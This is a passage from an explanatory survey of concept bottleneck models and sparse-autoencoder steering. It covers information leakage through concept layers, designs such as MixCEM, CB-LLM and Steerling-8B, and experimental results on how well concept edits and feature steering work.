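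Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that ordinary tests cannot tell apart. On computer-generated images of coloured shapes, two models that differed only in λ (0.1 and 0.01) both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. The researchers then corrected all the concepts and compared each model's accuracy with that of an f trained on true concepts. The model with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the model with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points. Both leakage scores were higher for the model that lost accuracy, but the surplus-accuracy measure would be zero for both models.

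Across many models on six artificial datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this loss ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. Leakage accounts for between 29% and 71% of the variation in the loss, and the weakest correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Interconcept leakage had a somewhat weaker correlation with the loss on five of the six datasets. The scores are good enough for choosing between versions of a model, but they can't replace a test with actual corrections. Computing them also requires true labels for the concepts.

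Parisini and colleagues argue that a correction that lowers accuracy always indicates leakage, but that leakage may also be present when a correction raises accuracy. The first claim holds only if the labels are right. Accuracy can also fall because the "correction" is wrong, as in Shin and colleagues' example of black terns, whose wings are black even when the photo hides them.

The same experiments point to several causes of leakage. A low λ is the most obvious one, although raising λ never eliminated leakage. Logits leaked more than probabilities because they can encode more hidden information. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons.

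A less obvious cause is an f that is too simple. Designers often use a single weighted sum so that people can inspect the weights. If the true rule involves combinations of concepts, a weighted sum can't express it, and joint training pushes the missing part of the rule back into the scores, making them harder to interpret. On the coloured shapes with such a rule, a hard model with a weighted sum was right 85% of the time, and a soft one 99.8%.

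A concept predictor that is too weak for its task may also lack locality, a separate problem that Parisini and colleagues mention only in passing. Without locality, a concept's score responds to parts of the image unrelated to that concept. A user can still overwrite the score, but someone who paints over a bird's wing to see how the wing scores change may also shift the scores for its beak.

### Concept embedding models

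For every image and every concept, a concept embedding model computes one vector for "present", c⁺, and another for "absent", c⁻, and combines them according to the predicted probability p:

p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

The result goes to f. To correct a concept, a user sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. Both vectors come from the image, so whatever else the selected vector encodes about the image remains after the correction. In the cat-and-dog example, the corrected "fur" vector would still differ between a cat and a dog, so f could still tell them apart.

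That makes the design accurate and easy to correct, but it also means that good results after corrections are weak evidence that f uses the concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors for a yes-or-no concept never formed two simple clusters, one for yes and one for no. In every training setting tried, the vectors also grouped by the task's answer. Stronger training on the concepts made each vector more informative about the other concepts as well as its own. In earlier experiments the paper cites, removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely affected these models' accuracy.

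A correction to a concept embedding model can work for the wrong reason. Training applies random corrections, which always select the vector that matches the concept's true value. The model can therefore lower its loss by putting more information about the answer into the matching vector than into the other one. At test time, a correct edit then helps because it selects the vector with more information about the answer, whatever the concept means. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They detected it on one of three datasets, so it is worth testing for but is not a general property of the design.

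### Making a unit hold only its concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The objective requires that unit zⱼ be good enough to predict concept cⱼ. It doesn't require that zⱼ contain nothing else. A unit that somehow encoded the whole image would satisfy it perfectly, provided the concept could be recovered. Making a layer narrow and labelling its units therefore does not restrict what passes through it. (Nothing in the objective for text descriptions of activations rules out private codes either.)

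Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the missing requirement. A second small predictor works in the opposite direction and predicts the unit from the concept. Training penalises the difference between that prediction and the unit's actual value. For a yes-or-no concept, the prediction is simply 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so the penalty is proportional to

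(zⱼ − 3)² or (zⱼ + 3)²

depending on the label. If every photo with fur gives exactly 3, no room remains for the difference between cats and dogs. Training also adds random noise to each unit, which would largely drown out a code as fine as 0.63 against 0.69. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Corrections also become simpler, because a user can mark a concept as present by entering 3, a typical input to f. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule instead estimates a suitable logit from the training data.

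To see what extra information the units contained, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors off the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about those factors the units removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. One task was to name the shape of an object held by a robot arm, and the omitted factor was the arm's horizontal position.

| Design | Uncertainty removed about the omitted factor | Shapes named correctly |
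|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Plain bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% | 100.0% |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The last column shows how much of the plain model's accuracy came from leakage. The listed concepts contain little information about the object's shape, and designs that pass only zeros and ones to f got about 24% right. The plain model scored 76 points higher by using information that its concept labels don't cover. It also kept some information about the arm's vertical position, which was useless for the task, while the minimal models discarded all of it.

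The results on real photos are less clear. On CUB, a high γ reduced leaked information from 3.8% to 2.4%, a difference not much larger than the margins of error, and cut accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of objects and animals, leaked information fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The penalty encourages g to produce a clean unit, but g can do so only if it recognises the concept well enough.

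Corrections sometimes raised the plain model's error once users had made many. The minimal models with a low or medium γ responded best overall, especially when users corrected only some of the concepts. Removing leakage seemed to help mainly where the designs had leaked substantially. On the animal dataset AwA2, where none had leaked much, corrections worked about equally well in all of them.

### When the side channel has never seen such an image

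The minimal model loses accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete. Many designers instead add a side channel to preserve accuracy. Havasi and colleagues did this with up to 100 unlabelled yes-or-no variables and found that corrections remained about as effective as with a complete list. Marcou and colleagues later found that a wide side channel could make corrections almost useless unless training explicitly prevented this. Both groups used test data that resembled the training data.

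Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied what happens when the image is unusual. Their motivating example is a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read. The doctor's corrections should help most here because the model can't detect the concepts reliably. To imitate this noise, they changed up to 10% of the colour values in test photos to the minimum or maximum, which left the photos speckled but recognisable. The table gives the percentage of animals classified correctly on a version of AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 concepts.

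| Design | Normal photos: none corrected | All corrected | Speckled photos: none corrected | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 76.3 | 69.6 | 15.4 | 69.6 |
| Added unlabelled units | 89.4 | 92.4 | 18.1 | 28.6 |
| Concept embedding | 90.1 | 96.7 | 17.4 | 35.5 |
| MixCEM | 88.7 | 98.5 | 16.7 | 83.7 |

The side information clearly helps on normal photos. The plain model even becomes less accurate as its concepts are corrected, which is the cat-and-dog effect on real data. On speckled photos, the ranking of the two models reverses. With every concept set to its true value, the plain model is as accurate as on normal photos, because f receives the same numbers with or without the speckles. The concept embedding model still misclassifies almost two thirds of the animals, even with the same corrections.

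Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Correcting a concept leaves the side information from the image in place. When the image is unfamiliar, the side information can take values that were absent from f's training data, and their effect on f's output can outweigh that of the concepts. Suppose correct concepts put the right animal 4 points ahead of its nearest rival, and on normal photos the side information shifts this lead by between −1 and 2. If a speckled photo produces a shift of −9, the right animal ends up 5 points behind, and the user has no wrong concepts left to correct.

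Using a longer list of concepts does not prevent the damage. With all 85 concepts, which are enough to identify every animal in AwA2, the concept embedding model classified only 44.8% of the speckled photos correctly after full correction, compared with 99.5% for the plain model. On the birds, the damage was much smaller when users corrected the complete list (96.1%, against 98.8% on normal photos) but severe when the list was short.

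These comparisons suggest that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as a classifier that sees only the corrected concepts and not the image. On the short AwA2 list, such a classifier gets 76.4%. The concept embedding model scores 41 points lower on speckled photos, so a user would get more accurate predictions from the corrected concepts alone.

### MixCEM: letting side information fade when the model is unsure

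MixCEM, short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, is Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' attempt to keep the side information on normal images and drop it on strange ones. For each concept it learns a "present" vector and an "absent" vector that are the same for every image. It then adds a residual computed from the image, and scales the residual according to how sure the model is about the concept:

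vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × residual

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probability, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1. The model keeps 92% of the residual at p = 0.99 but only 5% at p = 0.63. It tends to be less sure of its concepts on unfamiliar images, so most of the side information disappears there. A correction then selects the "present" or the "absent" vector, as in a concept embedding model.

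f must predict well from the fixed vectors alone, so training includes a term that penalises wrong answers when f receives only those vectors, chosen according to the true concepts. Training also drops residuals at random. A final step uses separate images to adjust the predicted probabilities so that they reflect the model's real error rate more closely.

The success of corrections depended heavily on the term for the fixed vectors. Weakening it made corrections less helpful on both normal and speckled photos. Corrections still worked well when the researchers kept this term but removed the loss that trains the concept predictions. A model can thus respond properly to a person's concept values even if it predicts those values poorly itself.

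How much MixCEM helped depended on the kind of change to the images:

| Change to the test images | Result |
|---|---|
| Speckles, short AwA2 list | 83.7% after full correction, against 35.5% for concept embedding |
| Speckles, short bird list | 90.4%, against 44.6% |
| Photos reduced to a quarter of their size | Up to about 20 points better than concept embedding after full correction |
| Handwritten digits replaced by photographed house numbers | AUC about 31 points above concept embedding and 3 points above a probabilistic model |
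| Bird backgrounds that no longer match the species, short list | More than 10 points better than a concept embedding model with extra training on corrections |

MixCEM is mainly useful when the concept list is incomplete. With the complete bird list, the models ranked differently on photos with changed backgrounds. Before any corrections, the plain and probabilistic models were more accurate than MixCEM, possibly because their bottlenecks leave less room for information about the background. Complete lists also reduce MixCEM's advantage on speckled photos, since the plain model already gets nearly everything right once all its concepts are correct.

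It met the minimum standard on most datasets but not on CIFAR-10, where another model had generated the concept labels and many were probably wrong. The scaling also depends on the model having low confidence on strange images, so a network that is confidently wrong about one will keep most of the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that if an image is so poor that even an expert can't judge a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and its side information may continue to do harm.

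### Deciding in advance which concepts may affect which

CREAM, a design by Kalampalikis and colleagues, restricts the routes that information can take. A person draws a graph of which concepts may influence which other concepts and which answers, and the network sets all other connections to zero. For photos of clothing and accessories, "clothes" may influence "tops", and "tops" may influence the answers "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". A score for an unrelated concept cannot carry a code for "T-shirt", because it has no connection to that answer. A permitted score still could in principle, for example if the "tops" score were 0.91 for T-shirts and 0.93 for pullovers. CREAM can also include a side channel, which training discourages the model from relying on.

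The graph makes "clothes" an indirect concept, one that affects the answer only through other concepts. Correcting "clothes" in CREAM does not automatically update "tops", though a user might expect it to. The network computes "tops" from the hidden vectors for "tops" and "clothes", not from the finished "clothes" score, so overwriting that score changes neither "tops" nor the answer.

To carry the correction to other concepts, CREAM has to reconstruct activations for the layer just before the concept scores and recompute the other concepts from there. But many hidden vectors would give the same corrected value for "clothes", and they could lead to quite different values for "tops". An arrow in the graph shows that one concept is allowed to influence another, but the strength of that influence depends on what the network has learned and on which vector CREAM reconstructs.

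### Why wrong edits belong in the test

Nearly all these experiments replace mistaken concepts with true ones and check whether accuracy rises. If the model is already accurate, this test can show only a small effect. A model that gets 95 photos in 100 right can gain at most 5 from correct edits, whether it relies on the concepts or almost entirely on a side channel. Deliberately wrong edits can show a larger effect because any of the 95 right answers could change. If the model keeps its accuracy after someone reverses every concept, f is getting the answer from elsewhere.

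Testing incorrect edits can also reveal gains that have nothing to do with a concept's meaning. Under alignment leakage, a correct edit helps by selecting the vector that holds the answer. An incorrect edit selects a vector with less information, so the model may become unsure without moving toward the answer that the edited concepts describe. A test that used only correct edits would count this model as a success.

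The tester has to decide what result to expect before making an edit. Removing "stripes" from a zebra should make "horse" more likely, not just "zebra" less likely. Reversing concepts at random often gives a combination that fits no animal, which would make f's response hard to interpret. On datasets where each species has its own list of concepts, the tester can swap in the complete list of another species. A model that computes its answer from the concepts should then predict that other species, while one that relies on its side channel will tend to keep predicting the animal in the photo.

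As designers remove ways for information to bypass the concepts, correct edits should help more and wrong edits should do more damage. The added damage is evidence that f uses the concepts, but it is also a drawback because people make mistakes when correcting them, as the robot task showed. A side channel can reduce the harm from those mistakes, so how much of it to remove depends partly on how often corrections will be wrong.

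## Concept and caption layers in language and vision-language models

A bird classifier chooses once among 200 species, while a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens again and again, adding each choice to the text. A list of named concepts is unlikely to hold everything a language model needs, so the two main text generators described below, CB-LLM and Steerling-8B, both keep a side channel for other information. Setting a single concept can still change their output strongly, but most of the tests measure only whether the text has a requested topic or tone, which is easier to produce than a correct answer.

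### Setting a concept in a text generator

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, turned the open model Llama3-8B into a concept bottleneck model, or CB-LLM. The network's last activation goes to two layers side by side. One has a unit for each concept, such as "sports news", and the other has units without names. A weighted sum of both gives every token v in the vocabulary a logit:

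ℓ_v = Σ W_vc a_c + Σ U_vj u_j

Here a_c is the value of concept c, u_j is the value of an unnamed unit, and W and U are weights. A token's probability is e^ℓ, where ℓ is its logit, divided by the sum of e^ℓ over all tokens. Changing concept c from a to a′ adds W_vc(a′ − a) to the logit of token v.

In an invented example, the word "match" has a probability of 1% and a weight of 0.05 on the sports concept. Raising that concept from 0 to 100 adds 5 to the word's logit. Its probability rises to 60% if the other words' logits stay the same, but in practice many other sports words' logits also rise, so the probability of "match" increases less.

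Sun and colleagues steer by setting the target concept to 100 and all the others to 0. The concept layer then raises the scores of the same words by the same amount at every position, so context affects the output only through the unnamed units. The edit makes certain words more likely, but it affects the earlier layers only through the words the model has already written.

The unnamed units are a side channel that could make the concepts irrelevant. Sun and colleagues counter this with adversarial training. A small classifier is trained to predict the concept from the unnamed units, while those units are trained so that the classifier can do no better than give each concept equal odds. The classifier is not needed after training.

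To test the result, the researchers had the model generate 100 tokens from an empty prompt, then used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class.

| Texts | Classes | On target without adversarial training | On target with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 69% | 95% |
| News (AG News) | 4 | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 21% | 76% |

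The concept units' accuracy in classifying texts differed by less than half a percentage point between the two versions on every dataset. As with the knee X-rays, accurate concept predictions were a poor guide to whether an edit would work. An empty prompt is also an easy test because it contains nothing that could steer the text away from the chosen concept. When a chatbot with separate concepts for benign and toxic responses answered users' requests, its responses matched the chosen setting 91% of the time.

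Sun and colleagues also built classifiers this way, including one that rates Yelp reviews. When they switched off its "overpriced" concept, its ratings of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of these reviews as clearly complaining about price. The way the concept labels were made may explain the rest. Sun and colleagues scored each review by its similarity to each concept phrase, then set the score to zero if the concept belonged to the class opposite the review's. A positive review that mentions high prices is therefore labeled as not mentioning them. This step raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but it also trained the "overpriced" unit to signal a negative review, which is leakage built into the labels.

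### A code can satisfy the concept classifiers and still fail

CB-LLM stores a concept as one number, so a user can type in a high value. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied generators that store each attribute as 32 numbers. A trained module converts these numbers into changes at every layer of the language model. To request a positive review of a particular cuisine in the past tense, someone has to find suitable numbers.

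One method adjusts the numbers until small classifiers attached to the code predict the desired attributes. The classifiers did predict them, but the generated reviews matched them about as often as guessing would. Averaged over four attributes, 41% to 47% were right, compared with 42.5% for guessing. Much of the text was repetitive or unrelated to restaurants.

The codes were off-distribution, lying three to seven times as far from the training codes as codes that worked. In Llama-3.2 1B, they changed the activations about 40 times as much as a code taken from a real review. Penalising distance from the training codes raised accuracy in that model from 41% to 53%. Bing and Shao got 82% by training a small network to predict the average code of the reviews with the requested attributes. The average code did better than the code of a single real review, which also carries that review's quirks.

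This is relevant to other designs because people often check an edit by testing whether a probe now detects the new concept. Here the probe detected the new concept after every failed edit.

### Steerling-8B and its residual

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, trained Steerling-8B with concepts from the start. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions within a block of text and can fill several at once. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the model splits its final activation h at each position into three parts:

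h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum of directions for about 33,000 named concepts, each multiplied by the model's probability for that concept. The second, û, is the same kind of sum over concepts that the model discovered in training, which number about 100,000 according to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*. The residual, ε, is everything left over. Because the output layer is linear, each token's logit splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

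The split is exact however poor the concepts are, because the residual ε is defined as h − k̂ − û. Since the residual bypasses the concepts, training drops it at random to discourage the model from relying on it, and Madsen and colleagues track how much of each prediction comes from the concepts. That measure counts discovered concepts together with named ones, so a high value doesn't show that the prediction passes through any named concept. Anyone editing k̂ also has to hold ε fixed, because recomputing ε would cancel the edit.

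To steer, Madsen and colleagues do not overwrite a concept's probability. They take the concept's direction, scale it to length 1, and add it to the activations at every masked position, from a chosen layer onward. This is a steering vector, but one that the model learned as part of its own output calculation, whereas researchers normally have to estimate such a vector afterwards. Some concepts affect the logits more than others, so the strength is

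γ = τ / (largest logit change that a step of length 1 causes)

If that largest change is 0.5 for one concept and 2 for another, a target τ of 10 gives strengths of 20 and 5.

The exact split doesn't fully account for the effect of steering. A concept's direction has a known effect at the output layer, but steering adds the direction several layers earlier, and the layers in between can transform it.

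Removing a concept can also promote words that the concept suppresses. If a publishing concept adds 2 to the logit of "journal" and −1 to that of "breakpoints", subtracting three times the concept lowers "journal" by 6, as intended, but raises "breakpoints" by 3. Madsen and colleagues observed this with a real publishing concept, whose removal promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". Their remedy subtracts only the positive contributions, which leaves "breakpoints" unchanged. They combine this subtraction with a negative steering vector. Because the subtraction acts directly on the vocabulary logits, the disappearance of publishing words from the text is weak evidence that the model has stopped computing with the concept.

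Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested concept insertions for Guide Labs, using 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A language model scored how well the text expressed the concept and how good the writing was. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while quality fell 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371. The quality scale evidently goes above 1, so 0.783 is probably not a 78% success rate. The effect is large, but the only comparison is with no steering. The test also needs comparisons with a random direction of equal length and with an ordinary steering vector in a similar model. The steering-vector comparison would show whether building concepts into the model gives firmer control.

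### Captions as the only route from image to answer

A large model can avoid having a side channel. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes several captions for each image, usually five. A filter replaces class names and broader category names with a phrase such as "the object". A separate text classifier then scores every class for each caption and averages the scores across captions. The classifier never receives the image, so it cannot use anything the captions leave out.

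The model still recognizes images fairly well, correctly classifying 76.9% of the CUB birds and 81.1% of the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. It compares less well with other models on flowers, where it scores 84.2% and several concept models that use image features exceed 94%.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage by construction. The captioner does not train on the classifier's errors, so training doesn't push it toward a code that only the classifier can read. But the classifier might rely on the captioner's habits of phrasing, much as the classifier in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment relied on accidental patterns in concept scores. A person can inspect every word the classifier receives, which is an advantage, but can't assume that the classifier uses those words as a human reader would.

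To test edits, Cagliyan and colleagues took the test images from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. They added one phrase about the true class to each caption and ran the same classifier again.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | With one phrase added | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 60.6% | 72.8% | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% | 13.0 |
| CUB | 41.7% | 55.5% | 13.8 |

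The classifier clearly responds to a small change in its text, and the gains equal roughly a quarter to a third of the errors in these difficult classes. However, the experimenters chose the phrase by looking up the right answer, which in effect gave the classifier a hint. In practice, a person correcting captions would have only the photo and would have to notice what the caption had missed without knowing the class.

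The choice of phrase also helps. To find typical phrases for a class, Cagliyan and colleagues deleted phrases from the captions of correctly classified training images and measured how far the score for the right class fell. They later added the highest-ranked phrase for the class, so they had already selected it for its effect on this classifier, and it need not describe anything visible in the photo. Adding the top phrase of a wrong class would be a useful comparison, since a classifier that follows its text should then move toward that class. A test of human correction would give people the photo and captions without the label, and count both the errors they fixed and the right answers they broke.

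### Raising concept scores in a vision-language model

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds two concept layers to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. One layer scores the concepts in an image, and the other scores how strongly each concept goes with a piece of text, such as a class name. To compare an image with a class, the model multiplies the two scores for each concept, adds up the five largest products, and divides by the lengths of the two score vectors. Users can add a new class by typing its name.

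Shi and colleagues edited the image scores for all 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 classes. They increased the score of every concept labelled as present by a fixed multiple of δ, the 90th percentile of the model's positive scores.

| Edit | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | | |
| Add 0.5δ | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Add δ | 84.7% | 51.1% | 7.8% |
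| Add 2δ | 77.3% | 52.8% | 17.3% |
| Replace all scores with 0 or 1 | 49.4% | 45.7% | 49.8% |

Of the three additions, the strongest corrects the most errors, but it also makes so many correct answers wrong that the model ends up less accurate than before. Replacing the scores with zeros and ones is even worse. Unlike Koh and colleagues' independently trained models, this model learned from graded scores, so zeros and ones are unlike the inputs it was trained on. On the CUB bird dataset, the mildest addition raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%, but it made 9.9% of the previously correct answers wrong.

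To check whether the gain depended on which concepts they raised, Shi and colleagues shuffled the link between labels and concept scores. Each image still received the same number of increases, and each label was as common as before, but an increase meant for "striped fur" might now go to "wooden handle". Accuracy was 81.1% on ImageNet, slightly below the unedited model, and only 53.5% on the birds. The gain therefore does not come from raising a certain number of scores regardless of what they stand for.

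The shuffling comparison doesn't rule out that the concept labels contained a hint about the answer. Shi and colleagues used an object detector to label concepts, and they searched each training image only for concepts on the list for its true class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, a photo of a barber chair could receive increases only for concepts that go with barber chairs. Shuffling removes this hint along with the concepts' meanings, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

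One of their results suggests that the hint is powerful. When they deleted every concept that the detector hadn't searched for, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.5%, nearly as much as with the best edit, even though the only information the deletion used about the photo was its class list. A better control would raise concepts on the true class's list that are absent from the photo. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from the list. Alternatively, people who don't know the class could label the concepts.

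Users can also edit the text side. In one example, the model mistook a photo for a barbershop because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", though the photo contained no such sign. Setting that concept to zero for the class "barbershop" corrected the answer. This edit changes the model's description of barbershops, so it affects every later photo if left in place. A similar edit to "a customer" corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 and made two correct ones wrong.

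### A concept list inside an explainer

In all these models, the prediction depends at least partly on the edited layer. Researchers also use concept lists in explainers, which are separate models that answer questions about a language model. An encoder takes the language model's activations and keeps only the few highest-scoring concepts (for example, 16). A decoder, itself a language model, receives this list and a question such as "Why did the assistant refuse?" and writes an answer.

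Suppose the list includes "legal responsibility" and the explainer answers that the assistant is worried about liability. Deleting that concept may change the explanation to one about the user's safety, so the deletion is a good test of whether the explainer relies on its list. But the language model will refuse exactly as before, whether or not liability contributed to the refusal. To test whether it did, a researcher would have to convert the deletion into a change in the language model's own activations, as with any attached translator.

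## Steering with sparse features: weak, effective and excessive edits

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to edit a language model's activations by adding a feature's direction to them, which they can't do with an explainer's concept list.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes a value for every feature from the activation h and sets all but the largest values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum:

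ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here zⱼ is the value of feature j, dⱼ is its direction, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits the number of active features. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses 3,072 features to represent the activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each activation has 768 numbers, and at most 64 features can be active at once.

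To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set one feature f to a chosen value α and add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, h − ĥ. The reconstruction cancels out:

h' = ĥ + (α − z_f)d_f + (h − ĥ) = h + (α − z_f)d_f

Raising a "baseball" feature from 3 to 100 adds 97 times the feature's direction to the model's activation, so the edit is an ordinary steering vector whose direction comes from the SAE.

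Features have no names after training. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages in which it has its highest values and ask a language model what they have in common. Jørgensen and Hansen instead use posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. If a feature is active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere, they label it "baseball".

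### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Both kinds of label describe the inputs that activate a feature. The effect of adding the feature depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers respond to it. The training objective does not make this effect match the label.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) added each of two features to Gemma 2, an open model from Google, while it continued the words "She saw a". One feature is active on the word "primary". The other, from a later layer, raises the probability of "hair".

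| Strength | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A woman dressed in black | The same woman |
| Medium | A teacher who taught her son | A girl whose hair was a mess |
| High | "School" again and again | "Hair" again and again |

Boosting the first feature strongly mostly makes the model produce the word that often follows "primary", not "primary" itself. The feature seems to indicate that the model has just processed "primary", so boosting it works rather like inserting that word into the text. The feature's label is accurate but does not predict the effect of steering.

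Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens it would promote most if its direction went straight to the output layer. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they boost the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and measure how probable the listed tokens become. The "primary" feature scores 0.82 for input and almost zero for output, while the "hair" feature scores zero for input and 0.81 for output. In a sample of 100 features from each layer, features in the first half of the network tend to have high input scores, and features in the last third tend to have high output scores. Few features score high on both.

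Keeping only the features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered texts, from 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. Some of the increase comes from the test's design, because the same token list determines which features are kept and how success is measured.

Choosing features by how well they correlate with a behaviour has a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several steering methods and tasks and found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best for producing it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) boosted three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without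 steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Any strong push can disrupt a model, so these drops don't show whether the features take part in reasoning.

A feature's label can also match its effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images to give a driving model a reason to stop. The features that responded most to these edits also tended to change braking in the expected direction when they were boosted directly. Such agreement may be easier to achieve in driving than in text because braking is a single quantity with an obvious link to what is on the road.

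### Very large activations and the choice of features

Researchers can also delete each feature in turn and keep the ones whose removal most damages the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan found that this can select features that are useless for steering. The cause is massive activations, a few extremely large numbers in the activations of a few tokens. In the middle layer of GPT-2, they make a single direction account for 97% of the variance in activations.

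An SAE can reproduce this dominant direction in many ways. Suppose it has to produce the vector (10, 0). It could use one feature along (1, 0) with a value of 10, or two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with a value of 5, because their second coordinates cancel. If a researcher deletes the (1, 1) feature, the other leaves (5, −5), including a −5 that was not in the original activation. The damage is large, so the deleted feature looks important, although it only helped to rebuild the dominant direction. In four models, the loss of this cancellation accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage from deleting top-ranked features. Each training run also builds the direction from a different set of features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run.

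The dominant direction also inflates the usual measure of reconstruction quality, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. GPT-2's SAE has an FVE of 99.6%, but it misses about 13% of the variance outside the dominant direction. It reproduces that direction, which holds 97% of the variance, almost perfectly, so nearly all of the missing 0.4% comes from the other 3%. The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B has an FVE of 99.96% but misses a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

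To see how this affects edits, Delisle and Tan tried to change the verb a model expects. For example, "The key near the cabinets" calls for "is". They ran the model on a second sentence with "keys" as its subject, recorded the values of five features, and copied those values into the first run. They counted the edit as a success if it made the model prefer "are" and if copying from a third sentence, in which only "cabinets" had changed, left its preference for "is" unchanged. They picked the five features from the 50 most important ones on separate example sentences. The table gives the success rate, averaged over three training runs.

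| Model | Standard ranking | Ranking without features aligned to the dominant direction | SAE trained without the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Random features scored 0% in every model, so the standard ranking did no better than chance in the first three. Changing the ranking was enough to find useful features in those three without retraining the SAE. Gemma has a weaker dominant direction, and its results were about the same with all three methods.

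Even after the repair, most edits failed in GPT-2 and Qwen. The GPT-2 average was 9.0%, but training runs varied widely, scoring 6%, 18% and 3%. Copying one feature worked almost as well as copying five, so a single feature probably accounted for most of the effect.

### The strength curve

Copying half the difference between the two sentences' feature values had no effect in GPT-2, while copying twice the difference raised the success rate from 9% to 49%. In Pythia-1.4B, the rate rose from 32% to 73%. As with the bird species, an edit changes the answer only if it overcomes the current answer's lead. Here, that lead varies from sentence to sentence.

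In open-ended text, too much strength makes the model repeat itself, as in the "hair" example. A simplified calculation shows one likely reason. Before a transformer layer processes an activation, it rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose the steering vector is at right angles to the activation and α times as long. After rescaling, the original activation keeps this fraction of its normal size:

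1/√(1 + α²)

It keeps 98% at α = 0.2, 71% at α = 1, and 32% at α = 3. At high strengths, activations from very different texts become nearly identical, so the model loses much of the context it needs to continue sensibly.

The usable range differs between features. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths, from 100 to 575, for every feature. They chose the best strength using some of the test instructions and measured its effect on the rest, so their scores are not simply the best of many attempts. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that could shorten this search. In *Look Before You Steer*, they report that the number and closeness of neighbouring feature directions partly predict how much strength a feature needs, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.55. In Qwen3-8B, these measures predicted only whether a feature could steer the model at all.

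### Feature steering compared with prompting

A user who wants text about baseball can simply ask for it. AxBench compares the two approaches by giving a model ordinary instructions and a concept to work into its answers. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for fluency, and for following the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

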